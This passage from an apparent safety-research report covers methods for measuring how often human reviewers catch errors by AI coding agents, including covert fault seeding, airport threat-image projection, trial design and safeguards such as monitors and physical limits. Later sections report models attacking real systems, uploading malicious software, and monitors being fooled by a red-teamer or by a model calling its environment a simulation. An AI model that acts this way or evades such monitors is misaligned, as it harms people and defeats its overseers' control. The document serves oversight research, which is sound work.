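The forewarned test takes few resources, and a company can repeat it with the same people. It is useful for comparing two review tools or finding kinds of fault that nobody recognises.

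A cover story makes a laboratory test much more informative, as it did in Landman and colleagues' experiment with pilots. The laboratory test is the best of the four designs for finding causes because the researchers control everything else. Its weaknesses are that it must be short, since few people will spend six months in a laboratory, and that participants know they are in some kind of study.

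Covert seeding in live work gives the company less of that control. It cannot choose how busy the engineer is when the fault arrives, or whether a colleague has just warned her about the agent. But real faults arrive under the same conditions. The breast-screening study by Evans and colleagues used this design.

Only the retrospective search uses the agent's real errors, and it deceives nobody. But serious errors are hard to find because they are so rare. Suppose the robotics company's 50 engineers approve about 250,000 changes in six months, and 25 of those changes contain a dangerous fault. Rechecking 5,000 approved changes, chosen at random, would find an average of only 0.5 faults, even if the searchers missed nothing. The company would have to search all the changes with automated tools, then have experts examine what the tools found.

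It can estimate how many faults the search missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 20:

estimated total = (found by first team × found by second team) / found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

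If the engineers had caught 15 real faults in the same period, their catch rate would be 15 out of 35, or 43%. The method assumes that the two teams' searches are independent. But both will tend to find the easy faults, which makes the overlap too large, the estimated total too low, and the engineers' estimated catch rate too high.

The designs work well in sequence. A retrospective search supplies realistic faults, a test with forewarned engineers shows whether they can recognise those faults at all, and covertly seeding the faults into their normal work measures how often they do.

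### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security has used seeded errors in live work for at least two decades. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect a threat. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes three messages the screener may then see: the threat was projected, the bag contained no projected threat, or, if they didn't respond within a set time, they missed a projected threat.

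After catching a false image, the screener has to inspect the bag again with the image removed, because the bag might also contain a real weapon. If the screener presses the button and the system has projected nothing, staff search the bag. The system records the share of false images that each screener catches.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether this score predicts how well screeners find real objects. They analysed four years of data from a European airport, covering 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Across 1,184 of these tests, the odds of catching the item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score.

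The score is therefore useful for comparing screeners, but it overstates how many real threats they would catch. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than for the projected images. Difficulty probably explains some of this gap, since the odds of catching an item in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. The 79% also depends on which items the airport chose to use in the tests.

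One reason for high scores is that some false images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from an airport where the average score was 88%. They judged 34% of the images to be unrealistic. Some showed a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed a weapon where no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images to be unrealistic when the software had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had projected the weapon onto a bag. They had spent an hour learning what to look for, so screeners at work may notice fewer of these flaws. But a screener who learns to spot the flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

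Repetition may have the same effect. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each of the two image collections showed about 250 objects from four angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. A screener who worked there for all four years and was shown an average number of projected images would have seen each object about five times. Scores rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognize the images.

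Projection also makes threats much more common. The software inserted one into 2.9% of bags, while a screener may never see a real bomb. Airports raise the rate partly on purpose, to counter the prevalence effect and keep screeners motivated, but the score then measures the performance of people who find a weapon several times a week.

If every weapon a screener has ever seen was a projection, the screener may come to read the message "no projected image" as "no threat", although it should prompt a search of the bag. Buser and colleagues give this as a reason to keep running covert tests with real objects, which also cover hand searches.

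Finally, the usual system cannot measure false alarms, because screeners press the same button for any prohibited item, including water bottles. Some systems for checked luggage insert complete images of other bags, including harmless ones, so they can count false alarms. These systems work only where the screener cannot see the actual bag.

A company that seeds errors in code faces most of the same problems. An engineer could recognise a seeded fault by an unfamiliar naming style, an odd submission time or a missing link to earlier work. Before using a set of seeded changes, the company should mix them with genuine ones and ask engineers outside the test to pick out the fakes. If those engineers do no better than chance, the reviewers probably can't tell the seeded changes from genuine ones either.

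### Why a catch rate from continuous seeding lasts only as long as the seeding

Continuous seeding changes how the reviewers being measured perform. It makes errors more common, gives reviewers recent practice at finding them, and reminds them that the next change could be faulty. When the seeding stops, these effects fade and the catch rate will probably fall.

The signal detection model used earlier gives a rough estimate of how far the catch rate could fall after an evaluation ends. Suppose a company plants a fault in 2% of changes, while real dangerous faults occur in one change in 5,000. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 3, who weighs misses and false alarms equally, would catch 58% of faults, real or planted, as long as she could not tell them apart. The model predicts that she would catch only 9% once the seeding stopped and she adjusted to the real rate. If her criterion stopped shifting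 once errors fell to 1%, as some of the evidence suggests, she would still catch 49%. The company cannot know in advance which figure will be closer to her actual catch rate.

A safety case that uses the 58% must therefore make continued seeding a condition of deployment, at the same rate and with errors as varied and as hard to recognise. If the company stops seeding to save money, it loses both the benefit to reviewing and the evidence for its safety case. By contrast, seeding one covert error per reviewer every six months hardly changes how common faults are, so it measures something close to the catch rate without seeding, provided reviewers do not become suspicious.

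### Covert tests that are safe and fair

A covert test deceives employees about individual changes, so they should agree to the programme as a whole. Before it starts, the company can tell them that some of the changes they review over the next year may contain planted faults, explain why, and say who will see the results. Anyone should be able to opt out without giving their manager a reason. If many do, the company should report it, because the people who remain may be unusually confident or careful.

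A planted fault must never reach a robot. The company can keep a list of seeded changes where neither the reviewers nor the agent can read it. The merge system can then block every change on the list, no matter who approves it. The company should first test this block with harmless changes. Someone must also withdraw each seeded change soon after the reviewer's decision, before the agent builds on it or an engineer copies it. A colleague outside the test then reviews the genuine version, for the same reason that a screener has to inspect the bag again.

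An engineer who catches the fault should learn immediately and privately that it was a test, or she may stop a production line to investigate. Those who miss it can learn about it when the measurement period ends. Each conversation with an engineer should come before any general announcement and start by asking whether she suspected a test, since people may answer differently once they know. A working group in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues recommends combining numerical measures of oversight with qualitative ones. An interview could show whether an engineer never read the faulty line, or read it and decided it was safe.

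The company should not judge anyone by a single miss. If the average engineer misses half of such faults, one miss is little evidence of her ability. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before scores have consequences for a person, meaning that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Screeners needed an average of 214 projected images in half a year to reach it. No code reviewer will see that many seeded faults, so managers should receive only group results. Withholding individual scores also keeps the measurement representative, because engineers who fear punishment will send back more sound changes than they usually would.

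Reviewers will hear about a test if it lasts long enough. The Houston laboratory limits this by having a separate quality division prepare and submit its test cases. Of 973 blind samples submitted from 2015 to 2018, analysts recognised only 51 as tests. Engineers who share an office and a chat channel may be more likely to find out, so a company does better to plant all its faults within a short period than over a year.

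### A trial for the robotics company

Suppose the company wants to know how often its engineers catch a dangerous fault after six months of good work, and how much a warning would change that rate. Its 50 engineers are too few, so it runs the trial with other companies that use the same agent. Together they enrol 240 engineers in 40 teams of six.

The companies first randomly assign 20 teams to start reviewing the agent's code in January and 20 to start in mid-June. All the seeded faults arrive in the same two weeks at the end of June and the beginning of July, when the late starters have had the agent for about two weeks. Testing every team in the same period prevents engineers from hearing about the test from colleagues long before their own fault arrives. A randomly chosen half of the teams in each group receive a warning on the day of their fault.

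| Group of 60 engineers | Changes reviewed before the fault | What they hear on the morning of the test |
|---|---|---|
| New, unwarned | About 400 | Nothing |
| New, warned | About 400 | At least one of today's changes contains a planted fault |
| Experienced, unwarned | About 5,000 | Nothing |
| Experienced, warned | About 5,000 | At least one of today's changes contains a planted fault |

Each engineer receives one faulty change among the day's 40, at a random hour. Everyone in a team is tested on the same day, so that one engineer's discovery reveals little to the others. The faults come from a set of 12, all based on errors the agent has made and all able to pass the automated tests. Each fault appears five times in every group. All the engineers see the agent's usual description of the change.

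An engineer counts as catching the fault if she sends the change back or raises an alarm before approving it, and names the dangerous behaviour. Two assessors who don't know which group she is in read what she wrote and decide whether she caught it. The companies also record how long she spent on the change, and have the assessors examine a sample of her other rejections that week to estimate her false alarm rate.

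The most important result is the catch rate of the experienced, unwarned group, because it describes the people on whom the safety case relies. Suppose 27 of the 60 catch their fault, or 45%. If each engineer's result were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie between 33% and 58%. But members of a team share habits and news, so their results may be alike. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by a design effect:

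design effect = 1 + (team size − 1) × correlation within teams

With six people per team and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.5. The 60 engineers then provide as much information as 40 independent ones, and the range widens to 31–60%. A cautious safety case would use 31%.

Comparing all the warned engineers with all the unwarned ones gives the effect of the warning. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points. It could reliably show that the warning matters more after six months than after two weeks only if the effect differed by more than 40 points. Before the trial, the companies should write down these comparisons and how they will treat engineers who are on leave or guess that a test is under way.

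If one change in 5,000 is dangerous and engineers catch half of these, about 39% of the experienced engineers will already have caught a real fault by the end of June. These engineers should stay in the main analysis because the workforce in deployment will include people like them. The companies can report results separately for those who have not caught one, as a measure of the first-failure effect, although that group will contain a disproportionate number of poor reviewers.

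After the debriefing, all 240 engineers could take the robotics company's old two-hour test with new faults. If the experienced, unwarned engineers catch 90% of the faults on it after catching 45% at work, the company will know that its old test doubled the catch rate for this agent and this kind of fault.

### What a safety case should report about its evidence

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends replacing the mere claim that a human is in the loop with explicit tests of reviewing power. These should establish whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation to exercise independent judgement. For each oversight claim, a safety case should state:

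- **The oversight.** Which people check which actions, what reaches them after automated filtering, and what they can stop.
- **The warning.** What the reviewers in the test knew, and how many said afterwards that they had suspected a test.
- **The exposure.** How long they had worked with the agent, and how many serious errors they had already met.
- **The error rate.** How common errors were in the test and are at work, and whether the result depends on continued seeding.
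- **The errors.** Where they came from, how many kinds there were, and the catch rate for each kind.
- **The working conditions.** Workload, time per item, pay, and what the reviewers could see of the agent's own account.
- **The result.** The definition of a catch, the number of people who met a first error, the catch rate with its margin of error, and the false alarm rate.
- **The expiry.** The version of the agent to which the result applies, and the changes that would require a new test.

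Barrett and colleagues give a strict rule for the last item. Their detection target applies only to a stated combination of model, surrounding software and permissions. After an update to any of these, the agent may propose changes but not merge them until the company has repeated its tests. A company could hardly repeat a six-month human trial after every update, but it could rerun the forewarned test to check whether reviewers can recognise the new version's errors, and disclose that the unwarned result comes from an older version.

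*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* also suggests tracking how often reviewers escalate cases or overrule the AI, and how many near misses they report. A sudden fall in these numbers would be a reason to run a new test, but the numbers, like approval logs, cannot replace one.

For now, many companies will only have data from forewarned reviewers. Such data can support the claim that reviewers can recognise certain errors when they look for them, but not a catch rate for ordinary work. Even the forewarned rate may be uncertain. With only ten seeded errors, the robotics company's result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

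The company could honestly write: "Engineers who knew that some changes were faulty caught nine of ten planted faults. We have not measured how many they catch in routine work. Our risk estimate therefore assumes they catch none, and relies on the automated tests and the robot's physical limits." If the risk is too high under that assumption, the company can assume a higher catch rate and defend it, but it should show how the conclusion changes as the rate falls. If the system is safe enough only at a rate close to 90%, the company needs the unwarned trial, or a stronger safeguard, before it deploys the agent.

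## Can training, seeded errors or further safeguards make up for missed first failures?

Seeing a system fail during training can make people much less likely to miss the first real failure, but the benefit seems limited to failures of the same kind, and nobody has measured whether it lasts for months. Frequent seeded errors, software screening and second reviewers can also raise the catch rate, though each has drawbacks. A low catch rate may be good enough if an agent's errors are repeated and reversible, but for a single irreversible act, a company needs safeguards that work even when nobody notices the error.

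### Training with failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the cause and proposed a repair. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During an hour of practice, half of the students also saw it miss two of ten faults, while it worked perfectly for the others.

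In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny (the percentages fit 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11), so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

When the aid overlooked another fault later in the test, only 22% of the warned group missed it, about the same as in the group with failure training. By then, the warned group had also experienced the aid failing. Failure training therefore lets people first experience such a failure where it does no harm.

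Failure training did not help when the aid failed in a different way. At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students followed its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. The training had made students look at the system more often when there was no alarm, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students did. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which wrong diagnoses during practice made people check diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them look for faults when the aid gave no alarm.

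If the same is true of code review, a course whose faulty examples all lack a speed limit may do little to help an engineer catch a timing fault later. The robotics company can include every kind of fault it has seen in the course, but it can't train people on kinds that nobody has thought of.

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, people who had seen an aid fail were less likely to follow its wrong advice. Participants who had met a failure at the start checked 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and the difference did not shrink over two hours. None of 22 people who had seen an early failure followed wrong advice after five correct diagnoses, while 2 of 22 did so after 20. Two people are too few to show that the benefit was fading, and a two-hour experiment is weak evidence of whether it would last six months.

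Checking more also has limited value if people don't take in what they see. Of the eleven participants in that experiment who followed the wrong advice, five had looked at every reading needed to reject it. Four of those five seem to have had little or no awareness of what the readings showed.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training cannot prevent automation bias. The first conclusion is compatible with the results above because practice with a working aid is not the same as seeing it fail. The second is compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people missed failures even after seeing one. An hour of failure training is short compared with months of review, so a company could reasonably repeat it every few months without waiting for research on how quickly the effect wears off.

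### Making errors more common

Wolfe and colleagues tried to counter the prevalence effect by placing short blocks of searches with frequent targets between long blocks with rare ones. People were told after each answer whether they were right, but only in the short blocks. Caruso and colleagues report that people became readier to report a target and that this carried over into the next block with rare targets. This probably happened because people judged how common targets were from the blocks with feedback.

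Other researchers achieved a similar effect by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. A company could hardly do this to its engineers, because they would stop believing its feedback once they found out.

Practice bursts also lead to more false alarms. In the signal detection model used earlier, an engineer who went on catching 89% of faults at work would send back about one and a half sound changes a day out of the 40 changes she reviews. A burst of ten practice changes would take her two hours at her usual pace, so a weekly burst would use 5% of a 40-hour week. The laboratory searches do not show whether the effect of a burst on Monday would last until Friday.

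Becker and colleagues scattered known targets through the search instead of grouping them, and gave feedback after each one, which also reduced misses of rare targets. But when people had to look for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the known targets. Eye tracking showed that people's attention shifted toward items resembling the more frequent kind. They did not inspect more items or become more willing to report a target.

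Seeded errors can therefore teach reviewers what to look for without making them more careful in general. Airports that use threat image projection face this risk if their image collections are too narrow, as does a software company that keeps planting the same few faults.

Seeding also competes with other uses of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases with known answers did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. A company that has time for only one of these should not assume that seeding is better.

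### Screening by software

Software can pass on only suspicious items, so that errors are more common among the items reviewers see. Suppose a company has 1,000 changes a day, one of which contains a serious error, and a screen flags 90% of the changes with errors and 5% of the rest. Reviewers then see about 51 changes a day, and 1.8% of them contain errors instead of 0.1%. In the model, reviewers then catch 56% of the errors they see, up from 21%. Because the screen misses 10% of errors, the screen and reviewers together catch 51% of all errors.

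Reviewers would also have 20 times as long for each change. But the correct changes that the screen flags are probably the odd-looking ones, which are harder to tell from faulty changes. If the screen flagged fewer than about 45% of the errors, the system would catch fewer than if people had read everything.

The screen adds a new risk because nobody sees the changes it passes, whereas a person who reads every change has some chance of noticing any error. Reading a random sample of the passed changes would take too long to reveal the problem. In this example, about one in 9,500 of them contains an error, so someone who read 20 a day would come across one roughly every 16 months. A company can learn much more by planting errors in changes before they reach the screen, as Pistillo and colleagues propose.

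Anthropic's April 2026 risk update reports that Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. Automated monitors flagged both incidents, but a second filter, which discards 95% of what the monitors flag, did not pass them on to a researcher, probably because it gave priority to more catastrophic dangers. When Anthropic tested this filter by hiding five transcripts of harmful behaviour in a day's traffic, it passed on four.

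A small test like this gives little assurance about unusual errors or deliberate evasion. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways to get harmful actions past Anthropic's monitors, and the monitors detected almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to find and exploit such weaknesses without being told about them. That is a reasonable argument about deliberate attacks by that model, but monitors can also miss accidental errors that their designers did not expect.

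### Changing how people review

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support people who oversee agents, but they test none of them in their position paper. They mark two as their own proposals. One is to track whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers get tired. They base most of the remaining ideas on earlier research into how people think and work with machines.

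Some changes have experimental support, although mostly from tasks other than reviewing an agent's work:

| Change | Evidence that it reduces misses | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks and shorter shifts | A half-hour break reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's watching task | Rested reviewers still expect errors to be rare |
| Rotation between tasks | Proposed for agent oversight, but not tested on rare errors in an agent's work | Reviewers may know less about each system |
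| A chance to reverse a decision | Misses of rare targets fell from 31% to 10% in Fleck and Mitroff's search task | Helps only if the reviewer has already noticed the error |
| A second reviewer | Pairs missed fewer rare targets in a laboratory mammogram task | Roughly doubles review time, and both may miss the same errors |
| Different reviewers look for different faults | Reduced misses of rare targets in a laboratory search | Nobody looks for faults outside the assigned kinds |
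| Own judgement before the agent's account | Proposed for agent oversight, but RobotCorp's planned trial has not taken place | Takes longer, and reviewers may dislike it |
| Questions at high-stakes moments, such as "What would change your mind?" | Proposed for agent oversight, but not tested on rare errors in an agent's work | Reviewers may learn to answer by habit |

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* summarises the experiments with pairs and divided searches. Dividing the search is particularly interesting for code, because two engineers who look for different things are less likely to miss a fault for the same reason. One could check only what happens when a sensor fails, for example, and the other only what happens when a person enters the robot's workspace. At least one person should still read the change as a whole.

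Another promising safeguard is for the engineer to form her own judgement first, by writing down what the change does and what could go wrong before she opens the agent's description. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions. That is a reason to try this safeguard, but it does not show how many more faults she would catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so engineers may skip the step if they can.

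One proposal is to use planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining. A break does little harm even if the reviewer missed the error only through bad luck. Measures such as review speed and how often a reviewer disagrees with the agent are easier to collect, but collecting them amounts to workplace surveillance, and reviewers may start working to improve their numbers.

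### Is catching a few attempts enough?

Anthropic's reports contain a strong reply to concerns about low catch rates. A company may not have to catch every harmful act by a misaligned model, because one clear case can show that something is wrong and prompt a search for the rest. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "just a handful" of unambiguous detected attempts could lead the company to remove a model from key uses, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely.

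If c is the catch rate and n is the number of independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is:

chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − c)^n

With a catch rate of 21%, the chance of catching at least one attempt is 21% for one attempt, 69% for five and 91% for ten. On average, nearly four attempts would succeed before the first catch, and the company would have to find and undo them.

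This works well when harm is repeated and reversible. Suppose an agent keeps weakening the tests in a codebase. The company has a record of every change, so after catching this once it can search the agent's earlier work and restore the tests. It can do the same for an honest mistake repeated in dozens of places. Anthropic similarly limits its own claim, describing its after-the-fact monitoring as a significant defence against "the threats that we can recover from".

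A later investigation by Anthropic supports the idea that a company can search for other failures after finding the first ones. After finding four incidents in which models with unintended internet access attacked real systems during security tests, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of these for review by Claude, which found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic had missed one of the four in an earlier, narrower search because it overlooked a set of transcripts.

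The same incidents show the risk of relying on someone to make the first catch. They involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The earliest dated from January 2026 but did not come to light until at least August. Reviewers with a 21% catch rate would have an 81% chance of at least one catch in seven independent attempts, but only if someone reviewed the runs.

#### When there is only one attempt

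Anthropic argues that a model which attempts harm at all will probably do so more than once. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and independently attacks at each with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is:

chance of exactly one attack = n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

This chance is greatest when p = 1/n, and even then it is only about 37% if n is large. Anthropic concludes that the model will probably either never attack or attack at least twice.

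The conclusion is correct, but it combines two different outcomes. When p = 1/n, the chance of no attack is about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. So if the model attacks at all, there is a 58% chance that it attacks only once. If the expected number of attacks is 0.1, that chance rises to 95%. A model that rarely attacks is less dangerous overall, but if it does attack, the company will probably have only one chance to catch it.

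Some harms can also result from very few actions. Anthropic rates three of its eight pathways to catastrophe as requiring only a low frequency of misaligned actions: targeted sabotage of safety research, secret weaknesses in code, and a model copying itself out of the company's control. For these, it relies more on each step being hard enough that the model would make a noticeable mistake. That defence weakens as models improve, and it does not apply to an unintentional mistake in robot code, where one ordinary-looking change can injure someone.

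Anthropic expects most of its pathways to take at least a few days to become irreversible, which leaves time to respond after a failure is caught. But a robot arm can cause an irreversible injury in less than a second.

#### When a catch does not start a search

An engineer who recognises a dangerous line of code may treat it as an ordinary bug and send the change back. That prevents one accident, but nobody searches for other dangerous lines. If only half of all catches lead to a search, the chance that ten attempts lead to at least one search falls from 91% to 67%.

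thezvi raises a related doubt about Anthropic's argument, which is that dangerous misalignment may not look distinct from the misbehaviour that the company already detects and tolerates. Anthropic also says that it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations work. It expects them to catch blatant misalignment, but not necessarily subtle forms that leave no unambiguous evidence.

#### When everyone misses the same error

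The 91% figure assumes that reviewers have an independent 21% chance of catching each attempt. Suppose instead that half of the kinds of harmful change are fairly visible, with a catch rate of 40%, and half are nearly invisible, with a catch rate of 2%. The average is still 21%. But if an agent makes ten attempts of the same kind, the chance that reviewers catch at least one is over 99% for a visible kind and 18% for a nearly invisible one, which averages to only 59%. If reviewers always caught 21% of kinds and never caught the rest, the chance would stay at 21% however many attempts of the same kind the agent made.

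Automated monitors can have the same problem. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. If the model gave the same explanation in every attempt, running the monitors again would add little protection. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, did catch this behaviour reliably in tests.

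### Delays, reversibility and physical limits

A company can rely less on noticing errors by limiting what an unnoticed error can do.

Delays give people and automated checks more time to find a problem. Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave sensitive parts of its network, so copying a model's weights, the large files that contain what it has learned, takes longer and is easier to detect. If the weights filled two terabytes and the limit were ten megabytes a second, copying them would take more than two days. The robotics company could similarly run every change for a week on a robot behind a fence. This delay would help only if someone examined the robot's behaviour or an automatic alarm detected a dangerous movement.

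The argument that a few catches are enough can apply to an action if the company makes it reversible. If the company keeps backups that its agent cannot alter, deleting a database causes an interruption instead of a permanent loss. Releasing new code to a few robots at a time also limits the damage it can do before the company withdraws it, but neither measure can reverse an injury.

The company needs physical limits for that. A separate speed limiter could stop the robot arm from moving fast whenever a person is within reach, whatever the agent's code tells it to do. In the earlier example, reviewers who catch 21% of 365 serious errors a year miss 288. If a limiter prevented harm from nine in ten of these, 29 would remain dangerous. Raising the catch rate to 89% without a limiter would leave about 41.

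Such limits protect only against the harms they cover. A speed limiter won't stop an arm from dropping a heavy part on someone. Limits can also fail silently, as the filters against biological weapons did for eleven months in the case The Next Web reported. Anthropic believes none of its four security incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

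But a company can test a physical or technical limit directly. It can check every morning that the arm slows down when a test object enters its workspace, or try to reach the internet from a test environment before each run, and stop work if the limit fails. It can repeat these tests thousands of times without the problem that arises with reviewers, who learn to expect them.
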